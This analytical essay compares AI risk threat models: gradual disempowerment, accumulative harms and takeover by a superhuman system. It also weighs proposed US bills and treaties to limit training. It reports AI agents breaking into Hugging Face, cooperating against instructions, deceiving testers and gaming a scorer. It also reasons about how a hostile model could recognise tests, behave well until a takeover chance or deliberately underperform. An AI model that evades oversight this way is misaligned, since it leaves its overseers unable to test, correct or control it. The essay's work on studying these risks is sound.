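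Barten says the outcome would depend on when people noticed. If they noticed early, they could simply ban the use of AI that was giving the group its power. If they noticed just in time, they would win a major conflict, and if they were slightly late, they would lose it. If they were very late, there might be no conflict. He therefore prefers bans on particular uses, which governments would adopt after the technology exists. He considers this threat less likely than a takeover by a single superhuman system, because he expects one system to become capable of a takeover before people have put many systems in charge.

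During the break-in at Hugging Face, hundreds of agents cooperated although OpenAI had set them to work separately. They ran on only two models and did similar tasks, so the incident does not show that systems with rival employers would cooperate. But rival employers often buy the same few models. If copies of one model recognise and trust each other, Barten's balance of power may have fewer independent parties than there are employers.

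### How people could lose influence without a takeover

*Gradual Disempowerment* (Kulveit, Douglas et al., 2025) describes how humans could lose control even if AI systems never seek power or disobey anyone. It argues that economies and governments serve people as well as they do partly because people vote and choose what to buy, but perhaps even more because these institutions need people. A company needs workers and customers, and a government needs taxpayers, soldiers and officials. An institution that treats all of them badly enough eventually stops working.

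In the United States, about 60% of national income goes to labour and about 70% of spending comes from consumers. If AI does the work more cheaply, people lose the wages that let them decide, through their spending, what the economy produces. Companies that keep people in charge of important decisions may lose to faster competitors that do not. Early wage figures could be reassuring, because in a simplified model that Kulveit and colleagues present, wages rise while automation advances and then collapse before it is complete.

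Governments could change in a similar way. States funded by oil revenue are often less responsive to their citizens because they depend less on citizens' taxes. A government funded by taxes on AI companies might become less responsive for the same reason. It could also automate the police and the army, whose members can now refuse an order or let a hated government fall. People might still vote, but the government would lose less by ignoring them.

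The argument about culture is more speculative. Ideas have always needed people to spread them, so an ideology that ruined its followers tended to disappear with them. If AI systems wrote, chose and passed on most of what people read, a harmful ideology could outlast the people it harmed.

Kulveit and colleagues argue that if a healthy government tried to repair a failing economy, for example by taxing AI companies and giving everyone an income, it would only move the problem from the economy to politics. People would no longer be poor, but they would depend on the government for money while the government no longer depended on them. AI companies would also have the means to influence the laws that taxed them.

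Kulveit and colleagues distinguish two degrees of loss. In relative disempowerment, people stay comfortable but control a shrinking share of what happens. Suppose people direct 70 of every 100 units of spending today. If the economy grows to ten times its size and people's spending only doubles, they direct 140 units out of 1,000, or 14%. In absolute disempowerment, AI-run companies outbid people for land, energy and materials until people struggle to meet basic needs. Kulveit and colleagues argue that either loss could become permanent, and that even the milder one would waste an enormous amount of human potential.

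### Would votes and protest be enough?

*How to Count AIs* (2026), a paper on legal responsibility for AI agents, responds that people will keep the power to vote, elect representatives and regulate AI, and can redistribute income to those who lose their jobs. Pensioners are an encouraging precedent, because they do little paid work but have considerable political influence. However, workers have reason to protect pensioners, because they are related to them and expect to retire one day themselves. AI systems would have no such reason to protect people.

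Others doubt that legal powers are enough. *Policy myopia as a mechanism of gradual disempowerment in Post-AGI governance* (2026) argues that institutions will bypass human judgment because it is slow and expensive, and that people will then lose the expertise and standing to challenge AI decisions. They would keep their votes and official titles, but AI systems would make the real decisions. Risk assessors in the Dutch benefits scandal already had some of this problem, because they kept their formal authority but received scores without explanations.

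*Human-AI Mutualism Is Unstable under Capability Asymmetry* (2026) gives the disagreement a simple mathematical form. Consider an AI that does not care about people. Let d be how much it depends on them, c what a conflict with them would cost it, and s the share of resources they need. Peaceful arrangements are secure only while

d + c > s.

As AI becomes able to do without people, d falls towards zero and protection depends on c. Laws and courts can keep c high, but only if they can impose penalties that remain large compared with what the AI can produce. If AI systems also enforce the laws, people have to trust those systems. The result rests on an assumption, not a prediction, that the AI does not care about people, so it is a reason to work on AI's goals as well as on institutions.

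Jedlička (2026), in *Why do we need social singularity?*, objects that gradual scenarios treat the public as onlookers. They include pressures that worsen the loss of control but omit those that could slow it, such as protest, strikes and political conflict. English textile workers broke machines in 1811 and 1812, farm workers did the same in the 1830s, and American screenwriters demanded rules on AI in 2023. Many of the workers AI now threatens are skilled professionals, who may be better able to organise. He also doubts that the process would be uniform, because the European Union, China and the United States have very different institutions.

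This objection is convincing against any claim that gradual disempowerment is inevitable, but less convincing as a reason to wait. As Jedlička acknowledges, the machine-breakers' direct effect was often short-lived. Strikes also work because employers need the strikers, so people would have the most power to resist before AI could replace them. A cautious country could preserve an alternative, but Kulveit and colleagues expect competition to favour countries that give AI more control.

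*How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* (2026) defines permanent disempowerment as a loss of influence with no realistic way of ever restoring it. People routinely delegate decisions while keeping the power to change the rules or dismiss whoever is deciding, so evidence that AI makes many decisions is not by itself evidence of disempowerment. Evidence about whether people can still take those decisions back, and whether they ever do, is more important.

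### Small harms that add up

In *Two Types of AI Existential Risk* (2024), Atoosa Kasirzadeh, a philosopher at Carnegie Mellon University, contrasts a single decisive disaster with an "accumulative" one, in which many smaller disruptions gradually weaken society until some event causes an irreversible collapse.

She sets her example in 2040. Fake videos and personalised propaganda have made it hard for people to agree on facts. Household devices give hackers a way into important networks, governments watch their citizens closely, and automation has eliminated nearly 40% of the jobs that existed before 2025. Each problem looks manageable alone. Then an AI-driven cyberattack cuts off electricity on three continents. Financial markets collapse, and people who no longer trust official information riot. Errors in AI systems disrupt hospitals and communications. Governments are too busy with problems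 at home to help one another, and regional conflicts grow into larger wars.

Kasirzadeh considers the objection that civilisations have collapsed before without ending humanity. She replies that the modern world is far more connected, and that COVID-19 spread from one region to disrupt economies everywhere. This connectedness explains how a collapse could become global, but not why nobody could ever recover from it. Countries recovered from the worst disruption of the pandemic. Her scenario better supports the claim that accumulated damage could turn a survivable shock into a catastrophe than the claim that the catastrophe would be permanent.

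Another objection is that nobody could track or predict so many interacting harms. Kasirzadeh agrees that the harms are complex and concludes that governments need monitoring that can cope with that complexity. She proposes a network of bodies that watch different sectors and share what they find, much as financial regulators look for risks to the whole banking system. For a sudden takeover, she would add central oversight of advanced AI development. Her network would address a weakness of ordinary regulation, in which one agency handles chatbots and another hiring software, and neither has to consider the combined effects of failures in both.

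### Is adoption taking decades?

Barten's case depends on gradual adoption, and the evidence from 2026 is mixed. The share of American firms using AI rose from 18% to 22% in eight months, according to responses to one question in a US Census Bureau survey, cited in August by the Federal Reserve Bank of Minneapolis and the economist Alex Tabarrok. At that rate, six percentage points a year, the share would take more than 11 years to reach 90%. Firms would presumably take longer to let AI run them than to start using it, so these figures fit Barten's expectation quite well.

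By contrast, Anthropic reported in September that its model Claude led 26% of the company's AI research and development work in August, up from less than 1% in February. People still supervised this work, and the figure may be too high because Anthropic used its own models to rate the work. Even half that share would be a rapid increase over six months.

The average across all firms could therefore be a poor guide to the danger. A bakery that starts using AI affects its own customers, but an AI company that lets AI design its next model affects everyone who later uses that model. If AI systems take over model design before other work, later systems could improve faster than Barten assumes, and organisations that adopted AI slowly would all receive the improved versions at about the same time.

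### Where trial and error could fail, and what has to come early

The time that slow harm allows is useful only if people remain able to correct the harm. Gradual loss of control is easily survivable at first. By the end, people may be alive and even prosperous, but they may no longer control the institutions that could correct it.

The first problem may be that regulators don't notice the harm, since economic growth can hide people's loss of influence and AI systems may improve the statistics that regulators use. The harm would also be hard to trace because no single decision causes it. A bank might automate its lending, a ministry its paperwork, and a newspaper its reporting, each for good reasons, so there may be no defendant to sue or product to recall.

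The harm builds slowly for most of the process, so a fast response matters less, which is the best point in Barten's favour. Speed matters more if a war or cyberattack makes many systems fail at once, but people may lose the ability to withdraw the AI systems long before that. Christiano said on the podcast AXRP (2021) that once people had delegated their work to something like 100 billion AI workers, they would have no other workforce and the system could clearly stop them from reversing course. Acemoglu and Lensman's model of adoption gives each sector a fixed chance of being unable to switch back. In a gradual loss of control, that chance would rise each year as people became more dependent on AI.

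Barten may still be right that governments should address this threat by regulating the use of AI instead of its development. *Dimensional Characterization and Pathway Modeling for Catastrophic AI Risks* (2025) likewise predicts that much of the work will be managing AI's integration into society and meeting people's economic needs. But governments can regulate a use before it does harm, and they would have to introduce several of these rules while people still have the power to enforce them.

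Measurement has to start early because later figures mean little without a baseline. Kulveit and colleagues suggest tracking AI's share of economic output, the share of major company decisions made mainly by AI, and how effectively voting still changes policy. Research on individual conversations is useful but measures something narrower. *Who's in Charge?* (2026), a study of how people use language models, distinguishes distorted beliefs or choices in a particular situation from the permanent, structural loss that Kulveit and colleagues describe. It also notes that following an AI's advice is not necessarily disempowering. Governments would need several measures because any single one could become another target for AI systems to optimize.

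Governments could also reserve some decisions for people before AI becomes so good at making them that a ban would mean giving up a lot. Command of armed forces, control of the police and court judgments are obvious candidates, because whoever controls them can block later corrections. Barten's possible ban on AI chief executives would be a similar measure. Kulveit and colleagues support limits on AI's autonomy and ownership of property, but mostly as stopgaps. Companies have more reason to evade a limit if it makes them give up more profit, and a country that adopts one alone may fall behind. Agreement between countries would therefore be much more useful than a national ban.

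Norway is a hopeful example because it was already a stable democracy when it discovered its oil wealth, and it has remained one. However, the state still needs its citizens' work and taxes, so Norway's experience can't show what would happen if it needed neither. It still suggests securing voting rights, independent courts and a claim to income before people lose their economic leverage, since they may not be able to win them afterwards.

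Regulators also have to protect, in advance, the ability to return a job to people. Kulveit and colleagues point out that firms and workers may stop investing in skills as soon as they expect AI to replace them. If a hospital stops training radiologists because it expects AI to read its scans, it may have nobody to take over if the AI starts making mistakes ten years later. A regulator could require essential services to keep enough trained staff, practise working without AI, and use more than one supplier. These precautions would cost money every year and would seem unnecessary in most years.

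None of these rules reliably detects a system that behaves well only until it has enough influence. If Christiano's second scenario is possible, developers have to find out what goals their systems actually have before anyone gives those systems power, and may have to change how they train them.

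## Takeover by a superhuman system: the argument for acting before development

Barten thinks that to prevent a takeover by a single superhuman AI system, governments have to act before anyone develops such a system. His reasoning follows an older argument about existential risks in general.

Bostrom (2002), in *Existential Risks*, sorted dangers by how many people they affect and whether the victims can recover. Humanity could eventually recover from a world war fought with conventional weapons, but not from an existential catastrophe. Bostrom argued that people are badly prepared for such risks because their habits come from repeated disasters, such as epidemics, earthquakes and industrial accidents. Those disasters left survivors who could do better next time. Nobody could use the lessons of an existential catastrophe, so people cannot simply "see what happens, limit damages, and learn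 from experience".

Before the first atomic explosion, some people feared it might ignite the atmosphere. Physicists now know this was impossible, but Bostrom still counts it as an existential risk, because people have to decide using what they know at the time. By the same reasoning, a takeover could turn out to be impossible and still be a risk worth acting on today.

Bostrom wanted superintelligence, meaning AI far more capable than people, to be built early because it might help people survive other dangers, such as self-replicating nanotechnology. He also doubted that a ban on a profitable technology could ever be fully effective. He advised slowing down dangerous technologies and speeding up protective ones. He noted that people have experienced milder versions of some existential risks, such as the impacts of small meteors. Much of the later argument about AI concerns whether people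 will likewise experience milder harms from it before a catastrophe.

### The argument in steps

The best-known case against building superintelligence with present methods is MIRI's *AGI Ruin* (2022), by Eliezer Yudkowsky of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI). AGI stands for artificial general intelligence, an AI that can do nearly all the mental work people can. Yudkowsky and Nate Soares, MIRI's president, made the case for a general audience in their 2025 book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*. The part of their argument that concerns timing has four premises:

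1. An AI system could become able to defeat all human opposition.
2. If a system with that ability turned against people, the failure would be final.
3. Success in controlling weaker systems does not guarantee success with this one.
4. The danger can begin during training or internal use, before any release.

It follows that developers must assure the system's safety before they build it, or else not build it.

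The argument also depends on a real chance that the system would turn against people. Yudkowsky gives three reasons to expect this. Intelligence can serve almost any goal, so an intelligent system need not be kind. Almost any goal is easier to reach with more resources and nobody able to interfere. And developers do not yet know how to give a system the goals they want. He thinks that building such a system with present techniques would almost certainly kill everyone. The argument for acting before development requires a much lower probability, since even a small chance of losing everything can outweigh large benefits.

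Yudkowsky would accept a powerful system with a less than 50% chance of killing more than a billion people, provided it could do something important enough. He also thinks the safety problem is solvable in principle, and says that researchers with a textbook from a hundred years in the future could probably build a safe superintelligence in six months. But scientists usually find such solutions by trying, failing and trying again, and he thinks they will not get a second try with superintelligence.

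### Could one system defeat everyone?

Yudkowsky argues that AI will not stop at human ability. One of his examples is AlphaZero, which surpassed all human knowledge of the board game Go after about a day of playing against itself. He then imagines a system with internet access that designs microscopic machines and persuades or pays someone who doesn't know their purpose to make the first ones.

Go is a rather favourable example because its rules are fixed and a computer can simulate millions of games. A system planning to seize power would have to predict how armies, governments and unfamiliar machines behave, and practising on the real ones might reveal its plan. Yudkowsky replies that a much more intelligent system could learn from far less evidence than people need. That is possible, but nobody knows how much less. Lawfare's review of the book lists questions that Yudkowsky and Soares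 leave unsettled, including whether a hostile AI would succeed in overthrowing humanity.

*A non-review of "If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies"*, by an alignment researcher, argues that takeover involves several abilities, such as hacking and weapons design, which may reach dangerous levels at different times. But the researcher expects AI to far surpass the human abilities of 2025 in all these areas, and says that once society depends on many AI models, they could cause damage on the scale of extinction if they all turned malicious at once.

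One of these abilities, hacking, has already advanced a long way. OpenAI judged in *Path to Astra* (2026) that its model Astra could, with the right tools and access, find unknown flaws in many well-protected systems and exploit them without a person guiding each step. This is still far from defeating an army, and defenders can use the same ability to repair their systems. No one has proven that a system could defeat everyone, but the fear about the atmosphere was also unproven, and the critics have not given a reason to put the chance near zero.

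### Would the failure be final?

A takeover by a superhuman system would be permanent almost by definition, because a system that could defeat all opposition could also defeat any attempt to correct it. A more useful question is whether a weaker system would try first and fail, and so give people a warning.

A system might rationally attempt a takeover at poor odds if it expected its developer to replace it. Suppose it has a 10% chance of succeeding now and would have a 95% chance in a year. (The figures are invented, and the example ignores what the system might lose by failing.) Waiting is better for its goals only if it has more than about a 10.5% chance of still running then with the same goals. Companies often replace their models within a year, so an impatient system might well reveal itself early. But if it expected its successors to share its goals, it could leave the attempt to them.

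Such a warning would be valuable, but nobody can count on getting one. It would also provide little information about a later system that correctly predicted it could win.

### Do lessons from weaker systems carry over?

Yudkowsky and Soares divide the history of AI into the period before an AI could kill everyone or resist having its goals changed, and the period after. They argue that a superintelligence could do both, so it must never want to. Developers need methods for ensuring this that work in the second period, but they can test them only in the first.

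The book's online supplement compares this to choosing a dictator. Suppose you want to know whether your colleague Bob would abuse absolute power, so you make him pretend dictator of your town. He behaves well, but the townspeople could still beat him up or take the job away, so the trial cannot show what he would do with an army. Engineers sometimes get things right on the first attempt under conditions they could not reproduce beforehand, as with space probes, but Yudkowsky and Soares say this takes a solid theory of what is being built. They think AI researchers have no comparable theory.

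*AGI Ruin* adds that some problems may not exist in weaker systems. For example, a system has to be fairly sophisticated before it can behave well in order to deceive its developers. Yudkowsky guesses that about half of the problems of controlling superintelligence will first appear after this kind of deception does. To solve those later problems ahead of time in a laboratory, researchers would have to predict all the dangerous ones and reproduce them realistically, and the solutions would have to keep working in a much more capable system.

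OpenAI long took the opposite view of what people can learn from weaker systems. It initially withheld GPT-2 because it feared misuse, when it expected AGI to arrive in a sudden jump. OpenAI's *How we think about safety and alignment*, published in 2025, instead describes AGI as one point in a series of steadily more useful systems. If progress is continuous, the company argues, the way to make the next system safe is to learn from the present one. Releasing models in stages reveals how people misuse them, gives society time to adapt, and provides evidence that theory cannot.

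The post is more cautious than this summary suggests. It says that lessons from earlier models are "not definitive" for later ones, and that OpenAI may have to restrict some models to trusted users or not release them. In an earlier statement, *Planning for AGI and beyond*, OpenAI promised to change its plans significantly if the dangers of continuous deployment came to outweigh the benefits.

Miles Brundage, OpenAI's former head of policy research, still objected that the 2025 post would have the company release models unless someone had overwhelming evidence of immediate danger (Fortune, 2025). MIRI's *A response to OpenAI's "How we think about safety and alignment"* argues that the company's plan for surviving superintelligence depends on unproven assumptions, which OpenAI should have to prove. That burden of proof seems right, since the company is choosing to take a risk that everyone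 else shares.

The alignment researcher who debated the book gives the best defence of learning in steps. The researcher says there will be many Bobs, and they will gain real power gradually. One might do an intern's work, the next a manager's, and a later one might run a real town. A takeover would come as a surprise only if every one of them hid its intentions perfectly while still making mistakes at everything else. The researcher thinks it much more likely that people would see failures of growing size, which would give humanity "many shots" at the problem, though people might explain the failures away and could miss every chance.

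The book's defenders reply that people can learn from every visible failure and still miss the one that matters. Developers fix the deception they detect, which leaves the deception their methods cannot detect. They find out whether their improved methods are good enough only when a system can take over. Another participant in the debate points out that companies have not yet eliminated far simpler failures, such as models lying in their written reasoning or deleting people's code.

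A change of conditions does not prove that a method will fail. As one of the sceptics observes, a machine built in America usually works in Australia. But the gap that Yudkowsky and Soares describe does not depend on a sudden jump in ability. Even if a system's abilities grow smoothly, its incentives can change a great deal when its chance of success goes from hopeless to good.

OpenAI's experience in 2026 gives reason both to learn from deployment and to distrust the tests done before it. *Safety and alignment in an era of long-horizon models* (2026) describes a model built to work alone for long periods. In limited internal use, the model behaved in unwanted ways that tests before deployment had missed. OpenAI paused access, turned the failures into new tests, began to monitor whole sequences of actions, and restored limited access. When it replayed some of the old situations, the new safeguards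 caught considerably more of the bad behaviour. OpenAI fairly considers this a success for deployment in stages, but it succeeded because the failures were survivable and the model did not stop anyone from pausing it. OpenAI published the paper on 20 July, the same day it found evidence that its agents had broken into Hugging Face.

### When a model recognises a test

Learning from weaker systems is harder if a hostile model can detect tests and behave well until it has a real opportunity to take over.

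Some models clearly recognise tests. The agents that attacked Hugging Face knew they were being tested, because they were trying to trick the test's scorer, yet they misbehaved anyway. That is mildly reassuring about those agents, because a patient system would have given its developers no reason to worry. But we can't infer from their behaviour how a more strategic model would act.

A hostile model must be very good at recognising tests to undermine them, but it need not be perfect. Suppose, again with invented figures, that there is a 10% chance a new model is secretly hostile, and that a hostile model misbehaves whenever it fails to recognise a test. Its developer gives it 100 independent tests, all of which a harmless model would pass.

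| How often a hostile model recognises a test | Chance that it passes all 100 | Chance that a model which passed is hostile |
|---|---|---|
| 90% | 0.003% | 0.0003% |
| 99% | 37% | 3.9% |
| 99.9% | 90% | 9.1% |

A model that slips up on one test in ten would almost certainly be caught, but if it slips up on only one in a thousand, the developer would be nearly as uncertain as before. This supports the researcher who doubts that every Bob could hide perfectly, at least while models slip up often.

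But a hostile model has a simpler strategy, which is to behave well unless it is certain of a real chance to take over. It then doesn't need to be good at recognising tests, and the 100 ordinary tests would not expose it, because none of them offers such a chance. The developer would have to stage a takeover opportunity convincing enough to fool a system that may be more intelligent than the staff. Yudkowsky and Soares accept that researchers might instead read the system's internal workings and predict what it would do, but they object that such predictions would rest on a theory nobody had tested on a superintelligence.

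Success with weaker systems does not guarantee success with stronger ones, and few engineers would claim that it does. But this premise alone is too weak to justify stopping development. Supporters of a halt also need to show that the chance of failure is too high for the stakes, and nobody can yet measure that chance.

### Can the danger begin before release?

The break-in at Hugging Face showed that harm can begin before release. *AGI Ruin* describes a worse case, in which a system gets onto the internet without permission and uses the machines it can hack to build something more intelligent than itself. There is no sign that OpenAI's agents tried to build a successor.

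OpenAI's policy has moved towards earlier action. Its *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) explains that the break-in and Astra's abilities made it more urgent to strengthen monitoring, alignment and containment throughout training. Two weeks later, the company said that Astra required stronger safeguards during development as well as before release. A developer with these views can still expect to learn from successive models, but it has to start learning well before customers get access.

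### AI as normal technology

Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor reject most of the assumptions behind the takeover argument. In *AI as Normal Technology*, a 2025 essay published by the Knight First Amendment Institute, they predict that AI will transform society over decades, as electricity did, and that people will remain in control. They present this as the most likely course but give no probability.

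"AI as Normal Technology" separates the invention of AI methods from the development and use of products. Methods can improve suddenly, but organisations still have to rearrange their work to use them. The gains from electricity did not show up clearly in productivity statistics until nearly 40 years after the first generating stations, because factory owners first had to redesign their buildings and retrain their workers. One study found that 40% of American adults used generative AI in August 2024, but for only 0.5–3.5% of working hours.

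People adopt AI most slowly where mistakes are dangerous. Narayanan and Kapoor had earlier collected about 50 applications that predict people's behavior in order to make decisions about them. Most still relied on simple statistical methods that were decades old. More complicated models can fail in ways that are hard to foresee. Epic's tool for detecting sepsis, for example, did well in the company's internal tests but missed two-thirds of cases in hospitals. It had relied partly on whether a doctor had already prescribed antibiotics. AlphaZero could learn a game in hours, but self-driving cars took more than two decades of cautious trials because a crash on a real road does so much harm.

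Narayanan and Kapoor also consider superintelligence, as usually described, an incoherent idea. They expect a growing share of human work to consist of controlling AI. They favor making society more resilient to accidents and misuse, and reducing uncertainty about what AI is doing. They warn that drastic measures designed for uncontrollable superintelligence would make matters much worse if AI turns out to be a normal technology, for instance by increasing inequality.

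The account of slow adoption is convincing for hospitals and factories, and it helps explain why ordinary regulation suits many AI harms. It is much less convincing about takeover, because slow adoption protects people only from systems that need permission to enter, and OpenAI's agents entered Hugging Face without permission.

The break-in also fits poorly with their view that AI's benefits and risks arise mainly from deployment. That view lets them treat the speed of progress in AI methods as fairly unimportant. But a company that uses AI to develop AI could move quickly without waiting for the rest of the economy. Anthropic's estimate of how much of its research Claude leads suggests that this has begun.

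Narayanan and Kapoor argue more convincingly that knowledge of the real world takes time to collect. If a superhuman system had to experiment on people or machines before it could overpower them, somebody might notice. Resilience measures, such as better-defended computers and screening of DNA orders, would also help by raising the level of ability that a takeover requires, though they could not help anyone recover from one that succeeded.

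*AI as Normal Technology* warns about drastic measures, and the warning deserves weight because a long delay would do permanent harm even if the danger never came. Whether to act before development then depends on how likely a takeover seems. The paper gives reasons to think a takeover is unlikely, but it doesn't show that the chance is small enough to ignore.

### Could safety measures make things worse?

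Cappelen, Dever and Hawthorne conclude in *AI Safety* that safety work may increase the danger. They imagine a rock climber who is certain to fall. From four feet up, she asks for chalk to improve her grip. The chalk will take her higher but won't prevent the fall, so it would be kinder to refuse and let her break an ankle now.

Their argument about AI has the same form. A serious safety failure, which they define as an event that directly kills at least 10,000 people, will happen at some point. The more powerful AI is when it first fails, the worse the result will be. Safety measures postpone the first failure until AI is more powerful. People should not do what they expect to make things worse, so they should not adopt safety measures.

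Much depends on whether failure is certain. If there is a 1% chance of a disaster every year, the chance of at least one is about 63% over a century and keeps rising towards 100%. But if safety work halves the yearly risk each year, starting from 1%, the total chance stays below 2% forever. Cappelen and colleagues doubt that safety can improve this fast, since it depends on fallible people and institutions and each improvement is harder than the last, while causing damage doesn't require the same precision. Even if safety and danger stayed evenly matched on average, a temporary lapse could be disastrous. These are good reasons to expect some failures, but they do not show that a catastrophic one is certain.

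The argument also assumes that an early failure replaces a later one. Cappelen and colleagues themselves discuss a terrorist who plans to destroy a village of 2,000 people, then a town of 30,000 and a city of 400,000. Saving the village makes the town the first target, so the first attack is larger, but total deaths fall from 432,000 to 430,000. Letting the village be destroyed would make sense only if that helped to save the town or the city. They reply that it might, by leading the town to improve its security, and that nobody can be sure a final AI catastrophe will happen anyway.

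An AI company doesn't have to start over after a disaster, because it still has its computers, its research and usually its model. OpenAI resumed training within weeks of the Hugging Face attack. An early disaster might therefore kill people without preventing anyone from building the more powerful system later.

Cappelen and colleagues are more persuasive when they point out that apparent safety attracts money and speeds up progress. If a repair makes a model behave well enough to sell, the revenue can fund a more capable successor. That is a reason to check whether a safety measure also leads a company to build something more dangerous. It is not an objection to preventing development in the first place, and they list bans on some AI research and restrictions on hardware among the policies their argument might support.

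### If the ability to take over arrives gradually

Each premise of the takeover argument rules out a milder policy.

| If this premise were false | What might be enough |
|---|---|
| A system could defeat all opposition | Ordinary regulation and strong defences |
| Failure would be final | Fast detection and withdrawal |
| Success with weaker systems does not guarantee success later | Thorough tests on each generation before building the next |
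| Danger can begin before release | A strict release gate |

If a system can defeat everyone, it is hard to dispute that the defeat would be permanent, and the Hugging Face attack makes it hard to deny that harm can begin before release. The case for acting before development therefore depends mostly on whether such a system is possible and how far lessons from weaker systems apply to it. Because a mistake about either could be irreversible, a developer that cannot give good evidence of safety should not build the system. This is an argument against crossing a particular level of ability, and it would require governments to stop all AI development now only if they think developers may cross that level without noticing.

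If the ability to take over arrives gradually and visibly, governments can let development continue for longer and learn from it. They could watch for signs such as agents that escape containment, copy themselves or hide their actions, and require developers to stop at a capability level agreed in advance. Even a small final step between models would take developers beyond anything they had tested, so governments would have to set the limit well below the level at which a system might succeed in taking over.

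Regulators would also need enough time between steps to study the results. The alignment researcher who debated the book relied on METR's finding that the length of tasks AI could complete was growing about fourfold a year. By May 2026, the UK AI Security Institute estimated that one version of this measure was doubling every 4.2 months, or about sevenfold a year. Even if progress is smooth, regulators could have only a few months to understand a model before its successor is ready.

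Stopping one company would not be enough. Yudkowsky expects that within two years of the first developer becoming able to destroy the world, five others will be able to as well. He thinks restraint by the leading companies only delays the danger unless progress in both hardware and software stops everywhere. His figures are guesses, but any limit would still have to cover the companies close behind the leader. A gradual approach would give governments time to agree on a limit. The limit would have to apply before each training run that might cross it, because after the run the system would already exist.

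## Rules that would act before training

A limit on training needs a trigger, an authority to enforce it, and conditions for ending it. Members of Congress proposed two such laws for American companies in the autumn of 2026. Others want a treaty, because no national law can stop a developer in another country.

### The Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act

On 3 September 2026, the day OpenAI released Astra, Senator Bernie Sanders of Vermont became the first prominent American politician to call for an outright ban on superintelligence, according to Axios' *Bernie Sanders floats ban on superintelligent AI* (2026). Later that month he introduced the Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act in the Senate (S. 5493), and Representative Greg Casar of Texas introduced it in the House (H.R. 10538).

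The bill combines a temporary pause with a permanent ban. The pause would apply to AI systems trained with at least 10²⁵ operations, according to the Hong Kong newspaper The Standard. The European Union uses the same threshold to identify general-purpose models that may pose systemic risks. Nobody could train, modify or fine-tune a covered system, or deploy an unreleased one, until a new Department of Artificial Intelligence was fully staffed and had set safety rules. After that, companies would have to submit plans before development and get final approval before releasing a model publicly (Roll Call's *AI ‘superintelligence’ ban proposed by Casar, Sanders* (2026)).

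Read literally, the pause would also prevent useful repairs. A company could not retrain a covered chatbot that responded badly to suicidal users, or one that had started hacking other people's systems. Congress could exempt repairs, but companies might then describe ordinary improvements as repairs.

The pause would also have no clear end date. A department may go for years without filling every post, so officials who wanted a longer pause could hire slowly. Officials who disliked the pause could hire quickly and write weak rules. A fixed end date that Congress could extend would be harder to manipulate.

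The scope of the permanent ban depends on what counts as superintelligence. *The Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act*, Sanders and Casar's summary of their bill, includes any system that can match or exceed people across a broad range of tasks, or that somebody could easily modify to do so. The Standard describes a stricter test, under which the system must surpass people in most fields. Many researchers would call a system that only matches people AGI, and OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, said that Astra might already qualify. A ban on systems that match people could therefore apply to a product already on sale.

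The bill would also ban systems with "superintelligence precursor characteristics", which include deceiving people, modifying their own functions and helping to design nuclear, chemical or biological weapons. Anthropic already treats its latest model as able to help people make a known biological weapon, and OpenAI's agents deceived the people running their test in July. Casar says that the bill would not pause all AI, but it might ban several current models, depending on which tests the new department chose.

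A second definition of superintelligence covers any system that could plan how to disempower humanity and carry out the plan. This definition describes the takeover threat much better, but nobody can safely test for that ability, so regulators would have to rely on earlier warning signs.

People who recklessly broke certain provisions could go to prison for up to 20 years, which Sanders and Casar compare with the penalties for unlawfully developing nuclear weapons. Companies could lose their authorisation to operate and forfeit assets connected with the violation, according to Tom's Guide's *A new bill could ban powerful AI in the US*. Prison partly solves the problem Shavell identified, because an executive may fear it even when the company could never pay for a catastrophe. But the threat of prison helps only if someone can discover the training run before it produces a dangerous system.

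### The SAFE AI Act

On 19 November Representatives Sara Jacobs and Don Beyer, both Democrats, and Celeste Maloy, a Republican, published an outline of a milder bill, the Safe and Accountable Federal Evaluations of Artificial Intelligence (SAFE AI) Act. The bill would require frontier developers to write safety frameworks, report incidents and disclose more about their work, according to *Jacobs, Maloy, Beyer Release Outline For Sweeping, Bipartisan AI Safety Legislation* (Office of Congresswoman Sara Jacobs, 2026). Officials could impose civil penalties and stop a model that posed a serious and immediate danger. States could set stricter rules.

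The bill would reportedly also let officials limit how fast AI capabilities grow. Such a limit would target the danger more directly than a limit on compute. For example, if an intermediate version of a model could complete tasks more than twice as long as the previous model could, officials might require the company to pause the training run and study that version before continuing.

Developers cannot predict exactly what a training run will produce, so officials enforcing a capability limit would need a cautious estimate at the start and frequent tests during the run. The tests would also have to be hard to cheat, because the limit fails if a model deliberately does badly on them. A compute limit would still work in that case, because inspectors count operations.

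Most of the bill's measures would reportedly begin 18 months after it became law, so even if Congress passed it in January 2027, they would not start until July 2028. If the length of tasks that AI can complete keeps doubling every four months, close to the UK AI Security Institute's estimate, it would grow about 23-fold in 18 months (4.5 doublings). A model that can now complete a task that takes a person one working day would be followed by one that could complete a task that takes 23 working days, or about a month, before most of the rules applied.

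This extrapolates a recent trend, which could slow down or speed up. With a doubling time of seven months, the tasks would become about six times longer. Either way, officials could spend the 18 months writing rules for models that companies had already replaced.

Regulators need time to hire experts and consult on the rules, but some duties are simple enough to start sooner, such as registering large training runs and protecting model weights from theft. The AI Kill Switch Act, a separate House bill that would require companies to be able to shut their systems down, gives officials only 90 days to write its rules, according to Broadband Breakfast's *Rep. Ted Lieu Carries an AI Kill Switch Bill* (2026).

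### Treaties

MIRI's Technical Governance Team has drafted a treaty to halt dangerous advances in AI while letting people keep using today's safe applications. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, 2025) would keep the halt in place until development could continue without catastrophic risks, including human extinction, misuse and conflict between countries. A coalition led by the United States and China would limit the compute used in training and track AI chips to check members' compliance. The coalition would also prohibit some research, since better methods could make the compute limits useless.

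Barten has proposed a conditional treaty instead. Governments would agree now to stop potentially unsafe training if AI came too close to escaping human control. The treaty would require little of them until then, so a government that doubts the danger could still sign it. But members would have to agree on when the condition had been met, and the country with the best AI would have the most to lose by admitting that it had. Inspectors would also need access to data centres before that point, because a few months might be too short to negotiate that access.

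| | Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act | SAFE AI Act (outline) | MIRI's draft treaty |
|---|---|---|---|
| Trigger | 10²⁵ operations for the pause; dangerous abilities for the ban | Frontier development, reportedly with limits on capability growth | Training above agreed compute limits, and some research |
| Authority | A new federal department | Federal officials | A coalition of governments |
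| Enforcement | Prison, forfeiture and closing the company | Civil penalties and emergency orders | Tracking chips and checking how developers use them |
| End point | The pause ends once the department has its staff and rules; the ban is permanent | Officials adapt the rules as AI changes | Members agree that development can continue safely |

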